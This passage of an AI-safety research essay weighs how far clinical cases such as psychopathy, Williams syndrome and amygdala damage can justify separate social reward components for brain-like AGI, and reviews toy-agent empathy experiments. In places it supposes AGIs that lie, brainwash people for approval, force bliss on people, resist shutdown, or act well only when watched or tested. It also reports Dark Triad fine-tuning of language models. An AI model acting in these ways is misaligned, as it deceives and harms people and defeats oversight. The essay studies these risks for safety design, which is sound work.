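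Different approaches can also produce different results for reasons other than bias. Drug trials, long-term population studies and genetic studies all find that lower blood pressure reduces heart disease, but the effect is smallest in the trials and largest in the genetic studies. Lawlor and colleagues expected bias to produce the opposite order. Duration probably explains the difference, since the trials lasted 4.6 years on average, the population studies lasted 13.2 years, and the genetic differences had been present for about 55 years. Timing may similarly explain why amygdala damage made adult monkeys less cautious with other monkeys but made infant monkeys more frightened of them.

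Triangulation requires approaches that are unlikely to share the same flaw. Running several statistical methods on the same data doesn't meet this requirement, because any flaw in the data affects every method. Combining a trial of statins, a type of cholesterol drug, with a study of gene variants that act on the same enzyme as the drug doesn't meet it either, because the same side effect could bias both. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* notes that approaches can differ in their methods, the people they study or how they measure things. Research on psychopathy uses many methods, but nearly all of it selects or ranks people by ratings of callousness or a related questionnaire. If those ratings group together people who became callous in different ways, the twin studies, scans and effort tasks will all have that problem.

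### Four lines of evidence or one

The odds formula from the discussion of double dissociations shows how much a shared flaw can matter. Each new line of evidence multiplies the odds by its strength, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if the drive is separate than if it isn't.

Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20 per cent) that sympathy is a separate drive, and that each line of evidence favours a separate drive by 3 to 1.

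| Independent lines | Odds | Probability of a separate drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| 4 | 81 to 4 | 95% |

Four independent lines of evidence would leave the engineer fairly confident. But if all four came from studies of the same diagnostic group, and a fault in the diagnosis could have produced all four results, they would count as one line and the probability would be 43 per cent. A partly shared flaw would give a probability in between.

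*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes two cases in which different methods shared a weakness. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists repeatedly saw a small structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, using several methods and both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists now think the sample preparation created it. In 1944, Oswald Avery and colleagues used six different tests to show that DNA is the substance that passes traits between bacteria. Critics objected that all six used the same purified sample, which could have contained up to 5 per cent undetected protein. Avery's team was right about DNA, but the critics were also right that six tests of one sample gave less support than six independent tests would have.

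Multiplying the strengths also requires the lines of evidence to be independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. This is easy to get wrong when there are several rival explanations. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a man's indifference comes from a missing drive, 40 per cent from a low gain, 20 per cent from input that never arrives and 20 per cent from learning. A study then produces a result that was certain if the drive was missing or the gain low, and impossible otherwise. The result rules out the last two explanations and raises the probability of a missing drive to 20 out of 60, or 33 per cent.

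Three more studies of other kinds then rule out the same two explanations. The probability of a missing drive stays at 33 per cent, because none of the studies helps to distinguish a missing drive from a low gain. Multiplying all four results together would wrongly raise it to 80 per cent, since each result alone favours a missing drive over the three rivals taken together by 2 to 1. The four studies count as one line of evidence, even if they have no flaw in common.

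### Is varied evidence always better?

Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* that when tests are unreliable, two different tests can support a conclusion no better than one test done twice.

Suppose a test has a 20 per cent chance of working perfectly and an 80 per cent chance of being broken, and that a broken test gives a positive result 20 per cent of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true. One positive result favours the hypothesis by 2.25 to 1, and one from each of two separate tests favours it by about 5 to 1. Two positive results from the same test favour it by 7.25 to 1, because a broken test would rarely give two in a row, so the second is also evidence that the test works.

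This depends on broken tests making random errors. Claveau (2013) assumed instead that a faulty source is biased in one direction, so a test that gives one false positive will keep giving them. Under that assumption, repeating the same test in the example would add nothing, and two separate tests would be better. A faulty diagnosis is more like a biased test, because it would affect every study of the same group in much the same way.

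Even so, variety doesn't always help. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* compares testing the same consequence of a hypothesis twice with testing two different consequences. Suppose each consequence occurs half the time if the hypothesis is true and never if it is false, and each test has an 80 per cent chance of working. A broken test is equally likely to give a positive or negative result. Two positive results from separate tests of the same consequence favour the hypothesis by 41 to 1, while positive results for two different consequences favour it by only 25 to 1. When a result would be very surprising if the hypothesis were false, it can be more useful to confirm it than to look for a different one. For example, if silencing certain cells removed a mouse's sympathy and nothing else, a second laboratory should probably repeat the experiment before anyone did another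 brain scan.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the preference for variety is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that in these earlier models a faulty source provides no information. Most flawed studies in psychology probably still provide some.

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach offers a more practical test. A new study adds something if it can rule out an explanation that earlier studies did not. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggling in water. He tried other plants, which ruled out something peculiar to the first one, and then powdered minerals, which ruled out a life force. Schupbach argues that these nearly identical experiments didn't need to differ in any other way. By this test, a fifth study showing that callous people do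 little for strangers wouldn't add much, even with a new method, unless it also measured how much they cared about being liked.

Evidence can also conflict. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, gives the example of how influenza spreads. Doctors' experience suggested that it spreads by close contact, while mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane suggested that it spreads through the air. He calls the advice to seek agreement "worse than useless" in such cases, because using several methods produced the problem. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, replies that agreement is still a useful aim for research. Both points seem fair. An engineer can't tell from a disagreement which result to believe, but researchers can use it to decide what to investigate next.

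Stegenga also notes that different methods may not measure the same thing. A mouse's lever presses, a boy's squeeze of a handle and a teacher's rating can support the same conclusion about sympathy only if all three measure sympathy.

### What each explanation predicts

The grid below applies Schupbach's test to someone with unusually little sympathy, treating sympathy and the wish for approval as separate drives. Researchers have not yet tested many of the grid's predictions.

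| Evidence | The sympathy drive is missing | A gain on several social rewards is low | The input doesn't arrive | The person learned to be indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | The relevant genes affect one small circuit and only sympathy | The genes affect arousal, and approval is weak too | The genes affect how people look at or recognise others | Genes matter only through other traits and experiences |
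| Lesions | Damage to the circuit ends sympathy at any age but spares approval | Damage to arousal centres weakens both | Telling patients where to look restores sympathy | Damage that erases the habit could bring sympathy back |
| Imaging | With gaze matched, the response to distress is weak and the response to praise is normal | Both responses are weak, but the response to money is normal | The difference disappears when everyone looks at the same thing | A response begins and the person then suppresses it |
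| Modelling | Only the weight on others' welfare is low, and adding arousal barely raises it | The weights on several social rewards are low, and adding arousal raises them all | The weight is normal when the person knows what others feel | The weight changes when caring starts to pay off |
| Development | Sympathy is weak from the age at which it normally appears, in every kind of home | Low arousal comes first | Inattention to people comes first, and early help with attention prevents indifference | Ordinary sympathy comes first and fades after certain experiences |
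| Animal circuits | Silencing certain cells stops a mouse sparing its companion a shock but not seeking company | Weakening bursts of arousal reduces several social rewards but not appetite | Blocking a sense removes sympathy, and activating the drive's cells restores it | Upbringing changes behaviour while the circuit works normally |

Most existing studies can't distinguish a missing drive from a low gain, because they tested responses to sympathy and perhaps money but not approval. Gaule's boys and Lockwood's patients both worked less for a stranger who would supposedly never thank them. Repeating either experiment with a stranger who would find out and might be grateful would probably be one of the cheapest useful studies in the field.

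If Byrnes is right, though, the two explanations are harder to tell apart. He proposes that a single circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval, so a person who lost it would lose both, just as if the gain were low. Only the explanations' predictions about arousal would then differ. More than one explanation can also be true of the same person, so studies need to establish which differences exist and which came first.

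Williams syndrome would need a different grid, because explaining it by a strong attraction to people or by a weak wariness of them leads to similar predictions about almost everything except timing and familiarity.

### A proposed standard

Neither neuroscience nor AI safety seems to have an agreed rule for when a clinical case justifies a reward component, so the following standard is only a proposal. It requires more evidence when being wrong would do more harm.

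| Grade | Evidence needed | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | One well-documented patient or group with an unusual social reaction, and evidence that some other reactions are normal | Adding the component to a list of candidates |
| Prototype | Two lines with different flaws, at least one from outside the original diagnostic group, and evidence against at least two of the rival explanations | Building the component in a small experimental agent, along with a version based on any rival that remains |
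| Rely | Selectivity, a causal manipulation, a model that beats its rivals on new data and a developmental account, with no single flaw behind all four | Using the component in a system whose safety depends on it |

Suggesting a component requires little evidence because a bad suggestion wastes only a little time. Building a prototype takes more work, so it requires evidence from people or animals that researchers did not select for the trait in question. Someone also has to say what the component responds to, precisely enough for a programmer to write it.

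Relying on a component requires all four kinds of evidence. Selectivity means that the social reaction changes more than reactions to things such as food, money or effort, and researchers must test that difference directly. They should also include a second social reward, because otherwise a low gain on all social rewards would pass the test.

In a causal manipulation, researchers change the proposed mechanism, ideally in both directions, and observe what happens to the reaction. Liu's team did both, activating isolation cells in mice that had company and silencing them in mice that were alone.

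The model has to predict choices it wasn't fitted to, made by new people or in a new situation, better than models based on the rival explanations do. This guards against theories, such as Byrnes's account of arousal, that are flexible enough to explain almost any patient after the fact.

Researchers also need a developmental account of what a baby starts with, what experience the baby needs to develop the trait, and when the trait should appear. They then have to check this account in children with different upbringings. Without it, an engineer might copy an adult habit or build a drive that fails because it never gets the experience it requires.

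Four independent lines of evidence that each favoured a separate drive by only 3 to 1 would still leave about a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, which seems too high for something that people's safety depends on. If each line favoured it by 10 to 1, that chance would fall to about 0.04 per cent. All of this evidence concerns brains, so an engineer would still have to test the component in artificial agents.

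### What can replace what

Some kinds of evidence can substitute for others. An injury can serve as the causal manipulation if researchers choose patients by the location of the damage. An animal experiment can also serve if there is good reason to think people have the same circuit. A genetic deletion shows what started a trait, but it can't replace a manipulation of the circuit because it may affect the whole brain. Adoption studies and trials of foster care can supply part of the developmental account when researchers can't follow children from birth. Either imaging or people's choices can show selectivity, though choices are better evidence of what someone cares about.

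Brain imaging alone can't serve as the causal manipulation, however large the study. Recording more choices can't replace measuring arousal, because a low gain and a weak drive can produce identical choices. Evidence from mice, however extensive, can't replace some evidence that people have the drive.

### What should count against a candidate

A candidate should drop a grade when a good study finds a result that a rival explanation predicts but the separate-drive explanation doesn't. A missing sympathy drive would become less likely if callous people minded their own pain and losses as little as they mind other people's, if directing their attention made them care as much as anyone else, or if raising their arousal restored several social rewards at once. In that last case, the engineer should build a gain on those rewards instead of a separate drive. A candidate should also drop a grade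 if a large preregistered study fails to find the original difference.

When results contradict each other, a candidate's status should not change until someone explains the contradiction. The explanation may even strengthen the case for it, as length of exposure did in the blood pressure studies. Similarly, the conflicting vole experiments would be mostly consistent if the oxytocin receptor only speeds up bonding.

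Researchers should decide what would count against a candidate before they see the results. Otherwise, they can exclude any patient who contradicts it as an impure case. *A guide for planning triangulation studies* similarly recommends choosing complementary approaches in advance and interpreting their results together, rather than collecting whatever studies already exist.

Findings that look related can also weaken each other. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective whose suspects are half from La Jolla and half from elsewhere. Blond hair and type A blood are each found in 60 per cent of the La Jolla suspects and 40 per cent of the others, but only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The murderer probably came from elsewhere if he had both traits, although either one alone would make La Jolla more likely. Similarly, a man's indifference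 to others' suffering is some evidence that he lacks a sympathy drive, but it is much weaker evidence if he is also indifferent to praise.

### Psychopathy: enough to prototype

Research on psychopathy alone would only be enough to suggest a sympathy reward. It includes twin studies, brain scans, effort tasks and studies of infants, but most of these share the problem of how to identify callous people. The scan results are also inconsistent, and nobody has found the genes involved.

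Lockwood's patients raise the candidate to a prototype because the researchers chose them for the location of their injuries, not for being callous. They worked less for a stranger but about as hard as healthy people for themselves. Since they changed after an injury in adulthood, a loveless childhood is an unlikely explanation. The callous boys in Gaule's study knew exactly what John stood to gain, so missing information probably doesn't explain their choices, although they may still have paid little attention to him. Learning looks weaker as an explanation for the patients, and missing input looks weaker for the boys, which together is only just enough evidence to justify a prototype.

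A low gain on several social rewards remains a serious alternative explanation for psychopathy. An engineer should therefore build two prototypes, one with sympathy as a separate term and one with a shared gain on those rewards, without assuming that psychopathy shows which is closer to the human brain.

The evidence is far from enough to rely on either version. Nobody has shown that sympathy can disappear while the wish for approval stays normal, and no model of a missing drive has predicted new data better than a low-gain model. The developmental evidence is mixed, and either inattention to faces or fearlessness could come before the lack of sympathy.

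### Williams syndrome: enough to suggest

Williams syndrome has the clearest cause of the three conditions. People who have it are often anxious about things other than people, so their friendliness isn't just general fearlessness.

But an engineer wouldn't know whether Williams syndrome is evidence for a reward for company or for a wariness of strangers, which they might want to copy, weaken or leave out. The mice that worked harder for company don't settle this, and they also wanted less milk, so the effect wasn't clearly specific to company. The most useful new evidence would come from babies under seven months old.

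Liu's experiments on isolation cells in ordinary mice support a reward for company better than Williams syndrome does. The experiments were selective and causal, and they might justify a prototype even if nobody had ever described the syndrome. They don't show that Williams syndrome affects the same cells.

### Amygdala damage: not enough to suggest a missing drive

In 1994, SM's case was enough to suggest a fear component, but later results were reason to drop it. She recognised fear once she looked at people's eyes, and the carbon dioxide experiment showed that people without working amygdalae can still panic.

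The evidence for social wariness is no better. Experiments on patients' generosity to strangers gave conflicting results, and the same damage had opposite effects on infant and adult monkeys. These results suggest that the amygdala helps an animal learn whom to fear and whom to trust. That is a reason to study how an agent learns about people rather than to write a new reward.

Social wariness could return to the list with different evidence. For example, researchers might find cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem that make a young animal avoid strangers before any stranger has harmed it and show that silencing those cells leaves its fear of heights and predators unchanged.

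## Would a drive that is separable in people be separable in an AGI?

Even if researchers eventually meet the full standard for sympathy and show that people have a separate drive for it, an engineer who copied that drive into an AGI might find that it works differently there, or that it stops working when another drive is removed. Conversely, two rewards that nearly always occur together in people might be easy to separate in an AGI.

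### A different life

In Byrnes's theory, people infer each other's feelings with a predictor that has learned from their own experience. An AGI without a body would never have burned its hand, so its predictor might be unable to infer what someone feels when they burn theirs. In that case, even a perfect copy of the human sympathy circuit would produce no sympathy, because it would lack the input it needs.

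An AGI's upbringing could separate rewards that people have together. Byrnes attributes Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward to one circuit, but *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* says that watching lots of YouTube could give an AGI only the first. The people in the videos have feelings, but not about the AGI. To learn to want approval, it would have to talk with live people who could judge it. No child grows up only watching people on a screen, so no patient could have shown that the two rewards can be separated this way.

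An AGI's thinking speed matters because approval comes from people, who may be much slower. If an AGI thought a hundred times as fast as a person, it would do about four days' worth of thinking during a colleague's one-hour lunch break, with nobody to react to it. People's judgment and behavior tend to deteriorate without social contact, and nobody knows whether the same would happen to an AGI with similar drives.

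The difference in power worries Byrnes more, and he argues both sides in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. This deters him only because getting caught is plausible. A far more capable AGI could think of lies that nobody would detect, and if it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it.

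The optimist replies that Byrnes hates getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he will happily disagree with people in public when he knows they will think less of him. Pride in being honest seems to matter more to him than the risk of detection. People can also care what a cartoon character, who can't be brainwashed, would think of them. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that "it's not automatic". One person's introspection is weak evidence either way, and clinical cases can't add much because no patient has had that kind of power.

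### Leaving out spite

Byrnes would omit two hostile reactions, which he calls Schadenfreude Reward (enjoying an enemy's pain) and Provocation Reward (picking fights). A programmer could prevent both by fixing the circuit's friend-or-enemy sign at "friend". If the friendly and hostile reactions depend on different groups of cells, as Byrnes suspects, spite is also a better candidate for a separable drive than either of the rewards he wants to keep.

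He thinks sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would give an AGI without spite enough reason to stop bullies.

Byrnes worries that the circuit relies on the agent's own feelings to interpret other people's. If an agent has never felt spite, its predictor can't learn from that experience, so the agent may misread spite in others. Byrnes doesn't say exactly what would go wrong, but one possibility is that Zoe smiles because a rival has lost his job, and the agent registers simple happiness. Its Sympathy Reward would then make it pleased for her and inclined to help her get more of what pleased her. The agent might understand spite and predict what Zoe will do next, but the signal that reaches its reward function would still be wrong.

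One clinical finding suggests the problem may be limited. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied a dozen people born unable to feel pain. These patients judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did, but they tended to underestimate it when they saw an injury without the victim's reaction. So people can apparently learn to recognise a feeling they have never had, at least when someone displays it openly. But these patients had felt many other unpleasant feelings, and spite is easier to hide than pain.

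Byrnes tentatively suggests several remedies. A designer could keep the AGI's spite at a very low level, or include it only temporarily during training. But habits can outlast the drive that produced them, so an AGI that enjoyed revenge while it was learning might keep seeking it after the programmers removed the reward.

The other option is to leave spite out and find a different way to read feelings. The AGI would watch many people and form its own concepts of their emotions, and the programmers would then find those concepts inside it and label them. The AGI could then respond to an emotion without having felt it. Byrnes leans towards this approach but sees a dilemma. If the AGI keeps learning from the labels, it will eventually meet situations where they no longer match what the programmers meant, such as those created by new technologies. If it stops learning from them, its understanding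 of the world will keep changing until the old labels no longer mean what they did. There is also no complete list of human emotions to label.

### Sympathy without approval

An AGI with Sympathy Reward and no Approval Reward might keep everyone on heroin or, even worse, kill everybody and fill the universe with whatever feels the most pleasure. Approval Reward is meant to prevent both.

Byrnes thinks many autistic people have fairly typical compassion and only a weak desire for admiration, and they don't drug others to make them happy. This is little reassurance about an AGI, because a weak desire for admiration is different from none, and because neighbours, police and the need for sleep would limit a person who did want to force happiness on others.

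Power could upset the balance between sympathy and shame. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gains 5 units of Sympathy Reward from forcing one person into bliss and loses 20 to shame at overriding that person's wishes. The total is −15, so it leaves the person alone. Now suppose it can do the same to a million people at once. The sympathy adds up to 5 million units. If the shame also grew a millionfold, the agent would still refuse. But shame at being the sort of agent that drugs people may not grow in proportion to the number of victims. If it only reached 1,000 units, the agent would go ahead, even though the weights on sympathy and shame hadn't changed.

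Byrnes's optimist argues that some intermediate strength of Sympathy Reward should let it influence an agent without taking over, since it would override everything else if strong enough and do nothing if weak enough. Nobody knows where that range is. The pessimist argues that an agent might respect social norms at every step while gradually shifting them towards accepting forced bliss. The optimist expects an agent with foresight to notice this and object.

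Approval Reward alone would be no safer. Byrnes expects an AGI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because people react immediately to how honest it seems. It could end up lying and cheating for praise. A programmer can delete either reward with a single line of code, and the deletion could therefore make the AGI more dangerous even if every other drive kept working as before.

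### Agents that share each other's hunger

Researchers have begun to test empathy-like rewards in small artificial agents. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents to keep their own energy near a healthy level. In the simplest task, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that can't get food itself. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step unless the agent eats.

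The team compared agents that cared only about their own energy, agents that could also see the partner's energy, and agents whose hunger was coupled to the partner's:

total hunger = own hunger + 0.5 × partner's hunger

Hunger was about 3.0 at low energy and 0.05 at high energy. Suppose the agent is well fed and the partner is hungry. If the agent passes the food, it has a 10 per cent chance of going hungry, which raises its expected hunger by about 0.29. An uncoupled agent gains nothing from passing the food, so it should eat, but a coupled agent gains half the partner's relief, about 1.47, so it should pass the food.

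The trained agents did what this arithmetic suggests. Over 20 runs of each version, only the coupled agents reliably shared food, and seeing the partner's energy made no difference without coupling. Coupled agents that could see the partner's energy learned to give food when the partner needed it, while those that couldn't see it gave food indiscriminately. The results were similar in two larger worlds where the agents could move. They are hardly surprising, because the coupling is a sympathy reward with a weight of 0.5, and the uncoupled agents had no reward for helping.

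Another experiment bears more directly on the problem with spite. Each agent displayed its energy as an "expression" of five numbers. The agent with the food had to learn to decode these expressions by comparing its own expressions with its own energy, then apply what it had learned to its partner. The researchers also ran an ablation, in which they left this decoder untrained to see what changed. The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived in a world where the agent had to carry food to its partner.

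| Agent with the food | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the decoded energy, not coupled | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Sees the decoded energy and coupled | 2,812 | 1,182 |

In the bottom row, leaving the decoder untrained cut survival by more than half, although the sympathy reward was unchanged. In the middle row, the margins of error overlap. Coupled agents with an untrained decoder still did far better than uncoupled ones, a result Yoshida and Man did not expect and can't yet explain.

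Both agents produced their expressions in the same way, so one agent could safely use its own expressions to interpret the other's. An AGI's expressions would not be guaranteed to be produced in the same way as a human's. Researchers could test Byrnes's worry with little effort in the same set-up, by training the decoder in an agent that never runs low on energy and then checking whether it recognises a starving partner.

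Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built a simpler agent by hand, with no learning. The agent fetched food from one end of a corridor and carried it past a hazard to a partner at the other end. When Sanyal switched off the finished agent's coupling, or fed the coupling false information about the partner, the agent still fetched food but ate it instead of helping. A sham lesion, which left the coupling working, changed nothing.

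This is a very clean loss of one social drive, but the design guaranteed much of it. Without the coupling, information about the partner could not affect the agent's decisions, as Sanyal acknowledges. The agent also behaved identically under all 64 random seeds because nothing in the task was random, so the 64 runs provide no more evidence than one.

The agent also stopped helping when Sanyal left the coupling intact but raised the energy the agent needed to stay alive. At medium and high energy requirements, it made no rescues at any coupling strength Sanyal tried. Someone who saw only the behaviour might conclude that this agent lacked the drive.

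### The child in the vat

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested an empathy reward alongside another motive in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*. The task comes from a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns a point for reaching a goal and loses a little for every step. It can smash vats on the way, some of which have a person trapped inside. One extra reward term penalises needless damage, and an empathy term rewards the agent for improving the trapped person's situation, which it judges by imagining itself in that person's place.

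| Reward terms | Rescues when the vat blocks the shortest path | Rescues that need a detour | Empty vats left whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 98.7% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Goal and damage penalty | 0.3% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Goal and empathy | 100% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Removing empathy from the full agent ended the rescues but left its care for empty vats intact, and removing the damage penalty did the reverse. This is a double dissociation, and it is correct here to infer separate parts, because the programmers wrote the two terms separately.

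The top left figure shows that an agent with no empathy still rescued the person 98.7 per cent of the time, because the vat was in its way. Its apparent kindness disappeared once the researchers penalised damage or put the vat off to one side. An ablation study that used only the first task could have misleadingly suggested that the empathy term did almost nothing.

The agent in this world can get stuck in a vat itself, and Tong and colleagues regard that experience as the basis of its empathy. An agent that could never get stuck would provide another good test of the problem with spite. The experiment is less informative about human social drives, because the damage penalty isn't social and the trapped person never moves or reacts.

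None of these three experiments gave an agent a reward for approval, a gap they share with most studies of patients.

### Machines with something to lose

Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California (USC), wants to give machines a sense of vulnerability. *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a feature article by Crable for the university, describes the proposal he made with Kingson Man, who later worked on the food-sharing agents. A machine would treat certain internal variables as its own health and try to keep them in balance, which good actions would help and bad ones would upset. The article describes such machines as some way off and reports no experiment on them.

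Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that care could grow out of vulnerability. An agent that can be damaged or destroyed needs to keep its options open, and other agents can help it do so, so it protects itself by protecting them. Over time it may come to treat reliable partners almost as parts of itself. They propose simulations to test this but don't run any.

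The argument is weakest for an agent that can manage without people, which is also the case where safety matters most. If the agent protected people because it depended on them, it would no longer have that reason. The paper also concedes that an agent with a drive to survive might resist being switched off, though it suggests that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. If care did require a drive to survive, an engineer could not build an agent that cared but lacked that drive, even if the two looked separate in the code.

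A different USC project shows that a narrow change to an artificial system can affect its behaviour more widely. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on questionnaire items about psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. As few as 36 items made the models behave more like antisocial people on other measures too. Like the model that Berg and Lulla studied, these had learned from human writing, so a brain-like AGI might not react the same way. Still, an engineer who changes one social trait should check whether the others have changed too.

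### A better test

A better experiment would compare agents that have hunger, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward with versions trained without sympathy, without approval, or with a low gain on both. Each version would need at least 20 random starts, because a single trained network can be atypical. Researchers should report both the average and how many starts show a given pattern.

Researchers should also remove each reward before training in some agents and after training in others, as Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith did with the connections in their networks. If only early removal makes an agent callous, the reward mattered mainly for what the agent learned from it during training.

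Every agent would then do the same tasks. It would work for its own food, to help a stranger who never finds out, and for praise that benefits nobody. It would also judge what others feel, including feelings it has never had. If sympathy is separable in these agents, those trained without it should neglect the stranger but still work normally for food and praise. Low-gain agents should neglect both the stranger and the praise. The first pattern would match Lockwood's patients as far as anyone has tested them, and the second would match Byrnes's account of psychopathy.

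Finally, the researchers would vary whether anyone is watching and whether the others can stop the agent. An agent might, for example, treat others well in these percentages of trials:

| | Others can stop the agent | Others can't stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is watching | 95% | 93% |
| Nobody is watching | 94% | 30% |

These invented results would look excellent in any experiment that left out the bottom right cell, which most resembles a powerful AGI. The tasks should include chances to make others happy against their will, and the researchers should count it as a failure when an agent takes one. Otherwise an agent with too much sympathy and too little approval would get the best score.

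If the agents reproduced the clinical pattern, that would show that such a reward function can produce it, though the human brain might produce it differently. If removing sympathy also disturbed the agents' appetite or their reading of faces, the engineer would know that the reward wasn't separable in that design, regardless of the evidence from patients. Good results in a small simulated world would be only modest evidence about a powerful AGI. Even a simulated agent that nobody can stop has power over only a few simulated partners, and a more capable agent might behave well because it had worked out that it was being tested.

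## How much weight should clinical cases carry in design and research?

Tests of a reward component take time and may not predict how a powerful AGI would behave, so engineers also have to decide how far to trust the source of the idea. The source would hardly matter if they could properly test every component before relying on it. Engineers could reasonably let clinical cases guide the design, use them only to suggest hypotheses, or mostly ignore them. Byrnes's writing contains arguments for all three approaches.

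### Designing from patients

The best argument for letting clinical cases guide a design is that they come from complete, working minds. A toy agent has only the motives its programmers gave it, and a mouse can't describe what it feels. A patient has language, long-term plans, a family and dozens of other drives, so any side effects of altering one social mechanism could show up.

Patients can also reveal things an engineer would not have guessed. Without the case of SM, few people designing an agent to recognise fear would have thought to check whether it was looking at the eyes.

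Byrnes gives a broader reason to study how people differ. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he observes that some people are helping to make AGI safe while others are making the problem worse, so engineers need to know how adults end up with such different motives. He compares the settings in a person's genes to an AGI's source code, and the adult's disposition to the trained model. On this view, patients show what happens at extreme settings, which would be useful to someone choosing settings for a machine. But Byrnes plans to study ordinary personality differences next, not clinical conditions. Ordinary people are also much easier to recruit and don't need a diagnosis.

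Clinical findings are hard to turn into code. The LessWrong post that drew advice from two experiments on psychopaths is about as close as anyone has come to designing an AGI directly from such findings, but engineers who followed it might copy an effect of social reward instead of the reward itself.

### Waiting for the pseudocode

A more cautious engineer would treat patients as a source of hypotheses and wait to build the component until someone understood the circuit. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* says this understanding should ideally take the form of legible pseudocode, a program written loosely enough for a person to read. The pseudocode would have to fit people's behaviour and everyday experience, make evolutionary sense, and come with an account of how neurons carry it out.

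These requirements rule out different mistakes. A rule that gives a reward whenever status rises would explain a lot of behaviour, and evolution might well have favoured it, but the hypothalamus has no concept of status, so it couldn't implement the rule. A rule that made people equally fond of everyone might be easy to implement in neurons, but it is hard to see how it would have helped our ancestors.

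Byrnes's sketch of the desire to be feared shows what pseudocode can add to a clinical description. In simplified form, the rule is

reward for being feared = flag × other person's apparent fear × arousal

with the same flag and arousal as in the compassion / spite circuit. The evolutionary reason is simple, since an animal that others give way to gets first choice of food and mates without having to fight. But once Byrnes had written the rule down, he noticed a fault in it. If a bully is threatening both a man and his friend, and the friend cowers, the rule rewards the man for his friend's fear. Byrnes suggests switching the reward off whenever the man is afraid himself. A doctor's note that a patient enjoys dominating people would not have exposed this fault, and an engineer working from the note might have built it in.

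Everyday experience has also led Byrnes to change his rule for whose approval people want. He used to think they want it from those they admire, but now thinks they want it from anyone with whom an interaction feels important, such as a boss they only mildly like. The two rules could have very different effects in an AGI. One reason an interaction feels important is that the other person can strongly affect one's life, and perhaps nobody could do that to a sufficiently powerful AGI. Under the newer rule, it might care less about approval as its power grew. Programmers might get round this by choosing whose approval matters to the AGI, which Byrnes thinks they could do with software that recognises particular people on video.

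The obvious drawback of waiting is that Byrnes's own circuit doesn't yet meet his standard, because nobody has found the neurons. The Steering Subsystem contains hundreds of small groups of cells, and researchers have been working through them laboriously. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* gives some reason for optimism, reporting that in rodents, researchers have been as successful at finding the cells behind parenting and sociability as those behind aggression. Even so, the right pseudocode might not match the cells line by line. A single variable could correspond to one group of cells, to two groups that inhibit each other, or to no separate group.

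### Starting from the motives you want

Designers could also ignore clinical cases and start with what the AGI should want. *Two paths forward* calls the result a "controlled AGI". For example, they might decide that it should want to invent a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, then look for any reward function or other technique that produces this motive. This approach doesn't depend on whether anyone has ever lacked a similar motive.

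Byrnes reasons this way in the second half of his *Notes*. He considers several motives and asks whether anyone could write the code, whether the AGI would quickly help protect the world from other people's dangerous AGIs, and whether people would accept the plan. Without using clinical cases, he finds that an AGI that wants to be a helpful assistant does badly, because it will flatter people if it wants their approval now and may brainwash them if it wants their approval eventually.

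His favourite candidate, which he still expects to fail, is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that works out what people should do about AGI and tells them even if they don't want to hear it. Here he does draw on human psychology, using himself as the example. He hates being confused and loves understanding things. He thinks someone like that comes to admire other people who work things out, and Approval Reward then makes that person proud to be one too, much as someone who loves wine may become a proud connoisseur. The programmers would give the AGI the dislike of confusion and hope that it developed pride in honesty.

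Byrnes admits that he would never have proposed such a convoluted mechanism if he had known about algorithms but nothing about people. This could be a reason to keep studying people, since that may lead to other useful surprises, or to distrust the plan, since a convoluted mechanism may break in unfamiliar conditions. He thinks it would be quite surprising if the best plan imitated biology.

Another reason to give clinical cases little weight is that human kindness may depend on dozens of small circuits. An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests that evolution built many highly specific cost functions, which measure how badly a part of the brain is doing, to train different parts of the cortex. If kindness works this way, copying the one circuit that seems to be missing in a patient won't achieve much.

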